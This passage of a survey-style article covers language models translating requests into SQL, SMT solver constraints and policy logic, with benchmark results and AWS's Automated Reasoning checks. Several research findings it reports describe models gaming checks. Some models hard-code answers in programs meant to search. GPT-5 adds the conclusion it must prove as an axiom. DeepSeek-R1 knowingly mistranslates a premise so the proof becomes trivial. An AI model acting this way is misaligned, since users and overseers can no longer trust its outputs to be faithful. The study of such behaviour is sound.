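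Each task includes a follow-up question, and a system completes the task only if it gets both the original question and the follow-up right. On the full set, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of tasks in a fixed conversational format and 17.00% when it could decide when to explore the database or ask the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in the conversational format, 16.33%. These 2025 models worked under a tight limit on questions and look-ups, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

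Huo and colleagues examined 50 failed cases and attributed over 80% of them to gaps in the request that the system had not fully resolved. Systems asked roughly one question per task, although a task had around four gaps. GPT-5's score improved significantly when it received the clarification dialogues of two other models, so it had been failing partly because it didn't get the missing information, not only because of how it wrote SQL.

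### Correct answers that depend on guesses

Li and colleagues returned to the benchmark in October 2026 with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. They used only the first part of each task and only the gaps in intent and knowledge, which they call ambiguities. On BIRD-Lite, their version of the lite set, the model got 22.8% of tasks right when it had to answer immediately and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question the simulated user.

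Yet it asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in an average task. Execution accuracy can't detect this because it compares only the final results. Li and colleagues therefore define a **grounded success** as a correct result from an agent that asked about every annotated ambiguity. If the agent did not ask about at least one, a correct result is an ungrounded success and a wrong result is a **silent failure**.

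The table gives the percentage of BIRD-Lite tasks that ended each way under three approaches, which the following paragraphs explain.

| Approach | Grounded success | Ungrounded success | Silent failure | Wrong after asking everything | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to ask | 33.9 | 40.4 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Told to plan its questions | 42.1 | 37.4 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| PlanPool | 49.1 | 32.2 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 4.2 |

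More than half of the free agent's correct answers were ungrounded. An agent that ranks products by units sold without asking is right only if the shopkeeper meant units, and another shopkeeper could use the same words to mean revenue. However, the measure is strict. If an agent lists the highest value first without asking, its answer doesn't count as a grounded success, even though that order is a sensible default for a ranking.

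#### Forcing more questions

The simplest remedy is to make the agent ask more questions. Li and colleagues told it to ask a fixed number before answering, and accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. When told to ask ten, the agent asked about 9.5 on average. Of these, 4.8 matched an annotated ambiguity, 2.9 were answerable but concerned something non-critical, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. Since an average task has only 3.6 ambiguities, some of the 4.8 must have asked about the same ambiguity.

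Almost half of the questions therefore seem wasted, and few real users would put up with ten questions for one query. But the 88.9% accuracy is also the highest in the study, above PlanPool's 81.3%. Some of the apparently redundant questions may have helped, perhaps by confirming the agent's partial interpretation of an earlier answer.

#### PlanPool

Another approach is to have the agent explore the database, write a ranked list of questions, and then ask them. With this instruction, the agent planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3. After a few answers, it often started writing SQL without having judged the remaining questions irrelevant. The plan was just text earlier in the conversation, and nothing forced the agent to return to it.

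Li and colleagues' method, PlanPool, moves the list out of the conversation into a separate pool that software maintains. The agent can no longer question the user directly and has to take the top question from the pool. It can also add questions or explicitly drop ones that no longer matter. The software accepts a final query only when the pool is empty.

One museum task is to rank the artifacts that need urgent care. The agent began with five questions for the user. It first asked whether to rank by the vulnerability score, and the user replied that a simpler measure, the Conservation Priority Index, was enough. The agent then dropped a question about environmental risk, which only the vulnerability score needed. Next, it asked whether an existing column already held the index. The user said no, so the agent added a question about the formula and asked it immediately. After the user answered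 the two remaining questions, the agent submitted a query that passed.

Compared with planning by instruction alone, PlanPool raised ambiguity recall (the share of annotated ambiguities the agent asks about) from 80.8% to 87.5%. It also reduced silent failures from 10.5% to 8.2%, or from 18 to 14 of the 171 tasks. That drop would be weak evidence on its own, but silent failures also fell on the two other test sets.

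An agent can have fewer silent failures without giving fewer wrong answers, because a wrong answer does not count as silent once the agent has asked about everything. On the larger BIRD-Full set, PlanPool cut silent failures from 11.1% to 8.4%, but the total share of wrong answers rose from 30.2% to 32.9%. An agent that reviewed its own SQL for unverified assumptions before submitting it had the best accuracy on that set, 70.7%.

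#### A simulated user and a filtered set of tasks

To keep SQL-writing ability out of the comparison, Li and colleagues first gave the agent every clarification in advance and kept only the tasks it could then solve, which were 171 of the 300 lite tasks. PlanPool's score of 81.3% would fall to about 46% if the other 129 counted as failures. Sullutrone and colleagues also found that eight open models often wrote the wrong query even after a useful clarification.

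The user in these experiments was also Claude Opus 4.8, answering from the reference query. In the museum task, this simulated user supplied a formula that puts artifacts in critical condition last in a list of those that need urgent care. The final query adds up three ratings of an artifact's importance, multiplies the sum by 10 minus a condition number, and divides by 30. The condition number runs from 1 for "excellent" to 10 for "critical", so an artifact whose ratings add up to 20 scores 20 × 9 / 30 = 6 in excellent condition and 0 in critical condition. The query then sorts the scores from highest to lowest. A curator would probably have objected to this formula, but the run still meets the definition of a grounded success.

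The annotators created the gaps in these questions by deleting details that someone had already written down, so the results provide little evidence about constraints that no user thinks to mention.

### Asking, guessing and showing both answers

If a model guesses wrong about what a request means, the user may never find out. Xu and colleagues tested how often models disclose such a choice, using 204 sets of three requests. In each set, one request leaves a calculation open, like the film example, and the other two each specify one reading. The prompt invited the models to state their assumptions and give alternative queries. Even where a model could compute both readings when asked for each separately, it returned both for the open request in only 15 to 58% of cases, depending on the model.

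Ordinary benchmarks don't reward models for handling ambiguous questions better. Xu and colleagues found 79 questions in the BIRD benchmark where a second reading was valid and gave a different result. For example, one reading returned two equally tall superheroes, while the other returned only one of them. Four models averaged 25% on these questions under the official scoring and 57% when either reading counted as correct.

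Their own method first decides whether a request has more than one reading. If it does, the method runs a query for each and shows all the answers. In a simulated conversation, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question, because the answers shown often included the one the user wanted. The simulated user always recognized the right reading, but a person comparing two similar columns of figures might not.

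This works well when a question has two or three readings, but not when it has many. Four independent choices with two options each already give 16 answers, and Xu and colleagues' method shows at most four. A system also can't list every possible age for "elderly" or every formula a museum might use for its index, so in such cases it has to ask the user.

A clarifying question is worth asking only if the answer could change the query's result. In *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026), a user wants total revenue from three completed orders, worth $60, $10 and $30, and one pending order with no recorded amount. SQL's `SUM` skips missing values, so the total is $100 whether or not pending orders count. If someone later enters $50 for the pending order, the total is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them, so the system needs to ask whether to include them.

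Liang and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The system runs the candidate queries on possible corrected versions of the data, and asks about a choice only after finding two runs that differ in that choice alone and give different answers. They tested it on 120 sales tasks in 1,920 simulated conversations. Answering from a single run gave 580 wrong answers. Asking about everything gave none, but it took four questions each time, 79% of which made no difference. The selective procedure also made no mistakes and averaged less than one question, though it ran about 13 of the 16 possible combinations. In these tests, the list of candidates always included the correct reading, but a real system first has to come up with that list.

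Commercial products handle ambiguous questions differently. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification where the people who set it up have told it to, and how Microsoft's Fabric data agent responds depends on the instructions given by the people who set it up.

### Declining to answer

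Asking the user to clarify doesn't help if the database has no table for administrative staff. The system should then return no query and explain what is missing, which researchers call abstention. It can also abstain when a question is ambiguous and nobody is available to clarify it, for instance in a report that runs overnight.

Models rarely decline to write a query unless the prompt warns them that the question may be flawed. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 sound questions from which these were made. The flaws included contradictions, missing data and ambiguity. With ordinary instructions, the models detected about 32% of the flaws on average, with Claude Opus 5.5 the best at 49%. A warning that the question might contain errors raised the average to 67%, and the models still wrote SQL for 90% of the sound questions.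 When told that the question did contain a flaw, the models detected 93% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 52% of the sound questions.

The mild warning is clearly the better trade-off, but it helps least with the underspecified requests discussed here. With this warning, the models caught over 90% of contradictions but less than 25% of ambiguous or unclear questions. In the failures that Lin and colleagues analysed, the most common fault was an unsupported assumption, such as treating "person with id 5" as an actor because the database had a table of actors.

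Other systems abstain when their confidence is low. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with a statistical guarantee. The system takes the usual vote, here among 50 queries, and uses the winning result's share as its confidence. It then uses questions with known answers to set a confidence threshold below which it abstains, so that it answers at most 10% of all questions wrongly. When SQL experts judged the answers, the actual rate was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. The guarantee requires the system's answers to the known questions to be graded correctly, but they were graded by execution accuracy on a single database, which marks some wrong queries as correct.

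Agreement among queries also doesn't reliably show that a request is clear. Xu and colleagues sampled five queries from each model for 55 of their open requests, and no model produced both readings for more than 14 of them. If all 50 queries rank the products by units sold, the system will assign full confidence to its answer, even though the shopkeeper never said which ranking to use.

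## Scheduling, trip planning and logic puzzles in an SMT solver

Making a timetable or a travel plan means searching through combinations, sometimes millions of them, which solvers are designed to do. A database query, by contrast, looks up recorded facts. In 2023, several research groups reported that language models did much better on such search problems when they wrote constraints for a solver than when they reasoned out the answer themselves. Models have since become far better at reasoning, and newer comparisons show more mixed results.

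### The idea in 2023

*SATLM*, a 2023 paper by Ye, Chen and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, divides the work on a word problem into parsing (turning the sentences into a precise statement of the problem), planning (choosing a sequence of steps) and execution (carrying out the steps). A model that reasons step by step does all three. A model that writes an ordinary program parses and plans, and the computer runs the program. In the paper's method, SatLM, the model only parses, and a solver plans and executes.

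One of their examples concerns three people who have caught 339 Pokémon between them. Alex has 5 more than Stan, and Stan has 13 fewer than four times Adelwolfe's number. How many does Stan have? Reasoning step by step, the model used the same letter for Stan's number and Adelwolfe's, and answered 66. When it wrote a program to carry out the steps, it rearranged the equations wrongly and the program returned −94. For SatLM, it only has to write down what the problem states:

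```python
alex == stan + 5
stan == 4 * adelwolfe - 13
alex + stan + adelwolfe == 339
```

The solver finds that Stan has 147, Alex 152 and Adelwolfe 40. The model never has to decide which equation to use first.

The prompt contains a few worked examples, each pairing a problem with its specification, followed by the new problem. The model then writes a specification for the new problem as formulas in Python syntax, which was common in its training data, and puts the matching English sentence above each formula as a comment. Ye and colleagues found that the comments made the translation more accurate. Software then extracts the formulas, passes them to the solver Z3, and reads off the value that answers the question.

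The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of their tests, all with an OpenAI model of the time called code-davinci-002.

| Test | Step by step | Ordinary program | Constraints and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems with systems of equations | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| General school word problems | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| Law-school admission puzzles | 23.5 | not tested | 35.0 |
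| Family relationships | 40.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| Deductions from stated rules | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |

The solver did no better than ordinary programs on general school problems, where the text usually suggests the order of the steps. It helped most on problems where the text only lists conditions. Its 35% score on the admission puzzles is still poor, and no solver can raise it if the formulas are wrong.

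Two other systems from 2023 used the same division of labour. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, had the model translate the text into first-order logic, which can express statements about "every" and "some", and passed the result to a theorem prover. Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, could call several solvers and, like the SQL systems, returned error messages to the model so it could repair its translation.

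SatLM used the solver's feedback differently, to withhold an answer when the formulas didn't run, contradicted each other, or allowed several answers. Finding several answers is a useful sign of a mistake in a puzzle that should have exactly one solution. For example, if the model leaves out the total of 339 in the Pokémon problem, many values fit and the solver can detect this. But a scheduling request often has several good answers, as Ann and Bob's did, so finding more than one doesn't mean that anything is missing.

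### Planning trips with Z3

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to TravelPlanner, a benchmark of requests for trips within the United States. In a typical request, a group of three from Atlanta wants to spend five days in two Minnesota cities on a budget of $7,900, staying in lodgings that allow parties and getting around without driving themselves. The benchmark's database holds 3.8 million flights, 9,552 restaurants and 5,064 places to stay.

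The model first turns the request into a list of steps in English, such as setting a variable for each journey and requiring the first one to take place on the first day. It then translates each step into code that looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and adds constraints to the Z3 solver, which searches for a plan that satisfies all of them. With GPT-4, a request took about four minutes and cost $0.74. Writing the code took most of that time, and the solver ran for 38 seconds on average.

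A plan passes only if it meets every constraint, and the difference in pass rates was enormous:

| Method | Validation set, 180 requests | Test set, 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, which looks up the information itself | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4, with all the information supplied | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| o1-preview, with all the information supplied | 10.0% | not tested |
| Mistral Large with Z3 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
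| GPT-4 with Z3 | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus with Z3 | 93.3% | 93.9% |

With the information supplied, GPT-4's test plans passed 80.6% of the individual common-sense checks, but only 15.2% of the plans passed every common-sense check. A solver is good at meeting many constraints together because it enforces all of them at once. LLM-Modulo, an earlier method in which external critics check the model's plans, closed part of the gap without a solver, reaching 65% with o1-preview. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't show what current models can do.

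#### Who supplied the common sense

Many of TravelPlanner's constraints never appear in the requests. The benchmark's designers decided what a sensible trip involves, and Hao and colleagues wrote those decisions into the three worked examples in their prompt. They include the following:

- The travellers never eat at the same restaurant or visit the same attraction twice.
- Each meal, attraction and bed is in the city where the travellers are that day.
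- Nobody drives their own car on a trip that also uses a flight or a taxi.
- Each stay is at least as long as the minimum that the lodging sets.

The worked examples also calculate how many rooms the group needs and require the travellers to return to where they started. A person wrote each of these steps in English, along with the matching code, and the model adapted them to new cities and dates. The 93.9% therefore shows that a model can reliably reuse a list of unstated constraints, not that it can come up with one. The score also depends on the benchmark marking plans against the same list. The first rule, for example, would be wrong for a family that likes to have breakfast at the same café every morning.

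The list also lacks some constraints, such as a limit on the length of a taxi ride. For the Minnesota request, Hao and colleagues print a plan that begins with a taxi ride of 16 hours and 26 minutes from Atlanta to Minneapolis, followed by a visit to a sculpture garden and dinner on the same day. The taxi ride home takes more than 17 hours, and the fares fit the budget.

Hand-written specifications can contain plain mistakes too. The worked example for this request covers a trip from 3 to 7 March, but its steps look up flights for 16 to 18 March.

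Hao and colleagues also tried the method on four other kinds of problem, such as dividing tasks among robots, giving the model one travel example and a few lines about the new problem. With GPT-4o, the method found the best solution in 72 to 100% of cases. One task required choosing high-scoring blocks, and its description included the rule that no block could be chosen twice. In two of 25 cases the model left out this rule, so the solver chose the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly.

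#### When no trip fits

Sometimes no plan exists, for instance when the budget is too small for the hotels requested. Z3 can then return an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. The system passes these to the model, which looks up more information and suggests a change. In one case the core involved the first flight. The model found no flights between St. Petersburg and Rockford and proposed another destination.

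On 39 impossible requests for international trips, the model with the solver found a workable trip within ten rounds in 78.6% of cases, averaged over six simulated users. One user accepted every suggestion, and the other five each refused to change one thing, such as the budget. Without the solver, the model succeeded in 25.2% of cases. Unlike a failed plan, the solver's unsatisfiable core shows the traveller which wishes conflict.

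### Translating compared with solving directly

The 2023 systems, and most of Hao and colleagues' comparisons, used models that did little reasoning before they answered. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought first, are much better at finding answers on their own. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether translation still helped. It later appeared at a workshop of COLM 2026, a conference on language models.

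They used four tasks:

- **Calendar scheduling:** find a time when everyone is free.
- **Trip planning:** visit several European cities by direct flights, with a given number of days in each.
- **Meeting planning:** meet as many friends as possible in San Francisco, given where and when each is available and how long it takes to get around.
- **Logic grid puzzles:** work out from clues which person has which pet, drink and so on.

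The researchers drew 100 problems at random for each task. They tested four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini-high and GPT-5) and two non-reasoning models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model tried to solve the problems directly, then by writing ordinary Python programs, and then by writing Python programs that called Z3. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model received that feedback and could revise the program up to five times. The researchers wrote out the constraints of every scheduling and planning problem by hand so that any valid plan counted as correct, not just the one in the answer key.

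Translation did worse than direct solving in 12 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a task, and in 4 of the 8 pairings with the other models. (The abstract gives the total as 15 of 24, one fewer than these counts add up to.) Translation did worst on trip planning, where it consistently lost to direct solving. On meeting planning, it beat direct solving for at least two of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The weakest model, Qwen2.5, did better translating than solving directly, much as the models of 2023 had.

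Ordinary Python also beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 pairings. This is surprising, because a program that calls Z3 only has to state the constraints, while an ordinary program must also implement the search. The likely reason is that models have seen far more ordinary Python. Incorrect calls to Z3's library were the main cause of crashes.

#### What repair can catch

Amonkar and colleagues sorted the results into crashes, programs that found no plan, wrong plans and correct plans. Repair removed most of the crashes and no-plan results, but it did not fix wrong plans because the software could not detect that they were wrong.

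Suppose a friend in San Francisco is free from 9:00 to 16:00, but the program gives the end time as 18:00. The solver may schedule the meeting for 17:00, after the friend has left. The program runs and the plan satisfies every formula, so there is no error to send back to the model. The opposite mistake, 16:00 instead of 18:00, occurred in the study. It makes the friend's window too short, so the plan may leave out a meeting that was possible. Repair starts only if the shorter window leaves no possible plan, and even then the "no plan" result doesn't identify the faulty line.

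The researchers read 80 programs that ran but gave no plan or a wrong one, half written by Qwen3 and half by GPT-5. Most contained a wrongly written constraint, which accounted for 95% of Qwen3's errors. Missing constraints and faulty use of the solver were much less common, although the paper's introduction and conclusion emphasize missing constraints more than this count supports. These problems state almost everything that matters, so the models had few unstated constraints to miss. The problems therefore don't test whether a translator can supply what a request assumes without stating.

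Repair also makes sense only if "no plan" means the translation was wrong. That was a safe assumption in the scheduling task, because the model was told in the prompt that a solution existed. But a real request may be impossible, and a model that keeps revising can then find a plan only by dropping or loosening something the user wanted. Hao and colleagues' system is better designed here because it proposes the change to the user.

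#### Why longer problems go wrong

Translation should cope well with large problems. Ten unknowns with eight possible values each have more than a billion combinations (8¹⁰), but the translator only has to write down the unknowns, their possible values and the constraints. A problem with twice as many constraints should take roughly twice as much writing.

Accuracy still fell steeply in the experiment as the number of constraints grew. Amonkar and colleagues compared the fifth of problems with the most constraints to the fifth with the fewest, excluding the easy calendar task. In 10 of 12 model-task pairs, Python programs were less than half as accurate on the problems with the most constraints, even with repair.

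Compounding errors explain part of this. If a model gets each constraint right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will translate a problem with 10 constraints perfectly about 90% of the time, but one with 100 constraints only about 37% of the time. The solver does the search, but it cannot correct a wrong number in the constraints. A model that writes ordinary Python instead also has to write a search that still works on the larger problem.

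### Programs that print the answer

Some programs did not search. In one trip-planning problem, a traveller has 16 days to spend 7 days in Bucharest, 7 in Lyon and 4 in Porto. The stays add up to 18 days because a day with a flight counts for both cities. The traveller must also attend a wedding in Bucharest during the first week.

The program that o3-mini wrote for this trip first stores the length of each stay in a variable. o3-mini worked out the flight days in comments, which the computer ignores, concluding that the first flight must be on day 7 and the second on day 13. The program then prints a fixed itinerary of Bucharest for days 1 to 7, Lyon for days 7 to 13 and Porto for days 13 to 16. Changing the stay in Lyon from 7 days to 6 would not change the output, because nothing in the program uses that variable.

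In November 2026, Amonkar and colleagues measured how common this is with newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. They needed to read the full reasoning, which isn't available for closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. They told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of 2,000 cases the model did some of it beforehand. Outright hard-coding was rare. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 47 printed an answer without computing it, and 40 of those came from GPT-OSS on meeting planning in Python. Another 88 fixed part of the answer in advance, such as the order in which to visit friends, and searched for the rest.

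The danger of hard-coding an answer shows only when the model's own answer is wrong. In those cases, none of the 19 hard-coded programs gave a correct result, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. When the model's answer was right, every hard-coded program passed, so a test that checks only outputs cannot distinguish hard-coded programs from searching ones. Programs that search independently can still repeat the model's error, as 37 of the 84 did. A model that misreads a sentence when answering is likely to misread it again when writing the program.

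Warnings in the prompt reduced the premature solving by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked better. The researchers replaced each person, time and duration with a name such as `Person1` or `T1`, and the program received the real values only when it ran, so the model could write down the structure of the problem but could not work out the answer. On the calendar and meeting tasks, this cut the text spent on solving by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. The method works only for problems whose values separate cleanly from their structure, which is less true of logic puzzles.

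The newer models also did worse on larger problems, though the drop was smaller than in the first study. Accuracy fell from 70% on the smallest third of problems to 51% on the largest third for meeting planning, and from 90% to 78% for logic puzzles. The follow-up did not test direct solving, so it doesn't show whether translation would still do worse.

### Bending the specification to reach an answer

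A model could also cheat more subtly, by writing constraints that guarantee a chosen result. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion that might or might not follow. The models wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, rather than for an SMT solver. The same cheating is possible in Lean because it checks that a proof follows from its axioms, the statements the proof takes as given, but not that the axioms match the English.

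In the main experiment, the model wrote the axioms and the proof together. The researchers sometimes told it to prove a conclusion true in one run and false in another. A faithful set of axioms can normally support only one of these proofs, so producing both would suggest that at least one set was unfaithful. The researchers also tried hinting to the model that a literal translation might not be enough.

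This rarely happened. When told to prove something, the models reported failure in 40 to 76% of cases. On FOLIO, one of the two problem sets, both proofs succeeded for only 3 to 5% of problems, and most of those had contradictory premises, from which anything follows. The researchers used another language model to help classify 124 wrong answers and judged that 95 of them were based on a faithful translation.

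The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two stages, one to write the axioms and one to prove the conclusion without changing them. Over three runs of each problem, GPT-5 broke this rule in 107 of 909 cases by adding axioms. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. On problems where this happened in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for the rest. This fits the worry about repair above, that a model that has to keep trying until something works may change the problem.

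DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it made errors earlier, when translating the problem. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule linking the place to the event, which the problem doesn't state. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, which made the proof trivial, and its reasoning shows that it had noticed this.

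Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's addition but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which is the same in both. Kim and colleagues also found that their model-based judge missed such errors. In another problem, it accepted "adores" as a translation of being the designer of something. Their finding of no systematic gaming therefore covers only what their checks could detect, in two models that are no longer the newest. A later section describes stricter tests of whether a translation is faithful.

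### Later comparisons and fixed vocabularies

Translation did better in a larger comparison from August 2026. The comparison uses the benchmark from *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), which is built from standard factory and project scheduling problems. In a typical problem, ten jobs must each pass through five machines in a given order, and no machine can handle two jobs at once. The problems average several hundred constraints, far more than a meeting request.

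In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), the same researchers ran 13 models on 300 of these problems. Ten models produced more valid schedules when they wrote code for a solver, and three produced fewer. The table gives the percentage of valid schedules for six of the 13 models. The last column is for SDDL, a small scheduling language discussed below.

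| Model | Direct answer | Solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 53.3 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 56.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 51.7 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 22.0 | 12.0 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 21.7 | 55.3 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 28.3 |

The direct scores may be unfairly low, because the prompt asked only for the final schedule and the models generally ran on their default settings, which can mean little or no reasoning beforehand. The jump from 0.3% for GPT-5.4 to 57.0% for its successor probably reflects such settings as well as ability. However, the models that wrote solver code got only one attempt, with no chance to fix errors.

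The schedules behind GPT-5.5's near tie also differed in length. Its valid direct schedules typically took 36.7% longer than the best known ones, while those from its solver code typically matched the best known. In factory problems of this kind, running the jobs one after another easily avoids clashes but makes the schedule very long. The two figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different sets of solved problems, but a solver should have the advantage here, since finding the shortest valid schedule requires a search.

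#### A language with seven statements

Sharma and Sharma's main proposal is to give the model less to write. SDDL has only seven kinds of statement, for things like tasks, resources and the order of tasks. Here is a small invented example:

```python
task("cut", machine="saw", duration=3)
task("sand", machine="sander", duration=2)
before("cut", "sand")
```

Ordinary software then turns these lines into solver code by fixed rules. It creates variables for the start and end times and adds the constraint that sanding starts after cutting ends. The model no longer has to use the solver's library correctly, and the software rejects anything outside the fixed vocabulary.

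With SDDL, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 21.7% to 55.3%, about level with the best results of much larger models. The share of runs that failed outright fell from 62.7% to 16.0%. In the remaining runs, almost 29%, the program ran but the schedule broke a constraint or the solver found no schedule. A fixed vocabulary prevents mistakes in the code, but it can't stop a model from copying a duration wrongly or leaving out a `before`. It also can't express constraints that its designers didn't foresee.

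### The case for translating anyway

Amonkar and colleagues' first study deliberately tested translation with a prompt that showed the models the format of the answer but no example of a specification. They also left out purpose-built pipelines because they wanted to study general use. Defenders of translation can fairly object that nobody would build a product this way. SatLM's prompts included worked specifications, and Hao and colleagues' prompts included the code for almost every step.

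Logic-LM's designers had to specify in advance what kind of reasoning a task needed. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model choose one of four solvers, including Z3, for each problem and then translate the problem for it. On a mixture of five tests, GPT-4o answered 92.1% correctly this way, compared with at most 75.1% without a solver, even when given a note about the kind of reasoning involved. But GPT-4o is an older model that doesn't reason at length, so this is weak evidence about the reasoning models that did well in the direct condition above. The solver pipeline also did worse than direct answering on FOLIO, the most naturally worded of the logic tests, scoring 69.1% against 76.0%. Small models did far worse with solvers than without, mostly because they wrote formulas that the solvers couldn't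 parse.

The other argument for translation is that people can inspect a specification. The researchers in these experiments could check every answer against a formal list of constraints, but someone planning a real trip has no such list. If the model answers directly, they have to compare the whole plan with everything they wanted. A specification puts each constraint on its own line, so they can easily spot a closing time of 18:00 that should be 16:00 and correct it with one edit.

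This is an advantage only if somebody reads the specification and understands it. Checking the plan itself may be quicker for a short schedule, and few people would read every constraint for a factory that has 700 of them. A list of Z3 constraints is also easier to check than a Python program that mixes constraints with a search, but models handled the list less well. SDDL is a promising compromise because its lines are readable and ordinary software writes the difficult part.

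Inspecting the formulas can also reveal missing assumptions. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, Z3 was notably more cautious than the language models, leaving many cases undecided because the formulas didn't contain enough information to settle them. Several models gave their most accurate verdicts when they, rather than Z3, reasoned over the formulas, perhaps because they filled such gaps with background knowledge. A lawyer would want to see those additions before relying on them, and the solver's undecided verdicts at least show which cases to check.

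## Checking text against company policies and contracts

When an employee asks a company chatbot about parental leave, the right answer depends on a policy that stays the same for every question. A translation layer can therefore turn the policy into constraints once, and people can correct them before anyone relies on them. The constraints in trip and meeting requests can't be reviewed in advance this way, because they differ with each request.

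Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, has sold a checker built on this idea, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. It is part of Guardrails, a set of filters that companies put around language models. After a chatbot answers the employee's question, the checker translates both into logic and uses a solver to determine whether the answer follows from the policy.

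### From a policy document to rules

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide for customers, gives this rule for parental leave:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The symbol `=>` means "if … then", so under this rule, full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave. The rule has three variables: `isFullTime` and `eligibleForParentalLeave` are true or false, and `tenureMonths` is a whole number. A variable can also be a decimal or take one value from a fixed list, such as the kinds of leave a company offers. The full list of variables is the policy's schema, and it limits what a translation can express, just as a database's columns limit a query.

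Every variable has an English description, which AWS considers the most important factor in accurate translation. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", a translator may not convert "2 years" to 24. A better description gives the unit and the conversion.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) explains how the software produces all this from a document. The software splits the text into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each one, using error messages to repair malformed lines. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Otherwise, if one page produced `tenureMonths` and another `monthsOfService`, a rule about the first would have no effect on the second. A 274-page document yielded 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

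People can then review each rule in a plain "if … then" form, which the software fills in from templates so that no language model can introduce a mistake at this step. A report links each rule to the sentences that support it. The software also looks for unused variables and contradictory rules, and the solver can generate test cases. With only the leave rule above, the solver could produce a full-time employee who is eligible after 3 months, and a reviewer who knows that this can't happen would see that a rule is missing.

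### Seven findings on one leave policy

In one of AWS's examples, a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about taking parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The translators split this exchange into premises, which are the facts it takes as given, and claims, which are what the checker has to verify:

- Premises: `isFullTime = true`, `tenureMonths = 18`
- Claim: `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`

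The solver can then settle the matter with up to three satisfiability checks:

1. Can the rules and the premises all hold together? If not, the finding is **impossible**.
2. Can they hold together while the claim is false? If not, the claim must be true, and the finding is **valid**.
3. Can they hold together while the claim is true? If not, the finding is **invalid**.

If the solver finds a case where the claim is true and another where it is false, the finding is **satisfiable**. In the example, the claim would be false only if a full-time employee with 18 months' service were not eligible. The rule excludes that case, so the answer is valid.

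Now suppose that the employee has been there for only 3 months and the chatbot still says yes. Most people would call this answer wrong, but with the rule above the finding is merely satisfiable. The rule covers employees with more than 12 months' service and leaves everyone else open. Readers of the policy take it for granted that *only* those employees qualify, and the solver needs that as a second rule:

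```
(=> eligibleForParentalLeave (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)))
```

A translator can't safely add this line for every "if" in the text. Another page of the handbook might grant leave to part-time staff after two years, and then the second rule would misstate the policy. Someone who knows the policy has to decide whether to add the line.

With both rules in place, the seven possible findings look like this. Some of the exchanges are adapted from Amazon's own examples.

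| Question and answer | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm full-time and have been here 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" "Yes." | Valid | The answer is true in every case the rules allow |
| "I'm full-time and have been here 3 months. Can I take it?" "Yes." | Invalid | The answer is false in every case the rules allow |
| "I've been here 18 months. Can I take it?" "Yes." | Satisfiable | It is true for full-time staff and false for part-time staff |
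| "I'm full-time and also part-time. Can I take it?" "Yes." | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |
| "Can they take leave?" "It depends on their situation." | Translation ambiguous | The translators disagree because "they" could be anyone |
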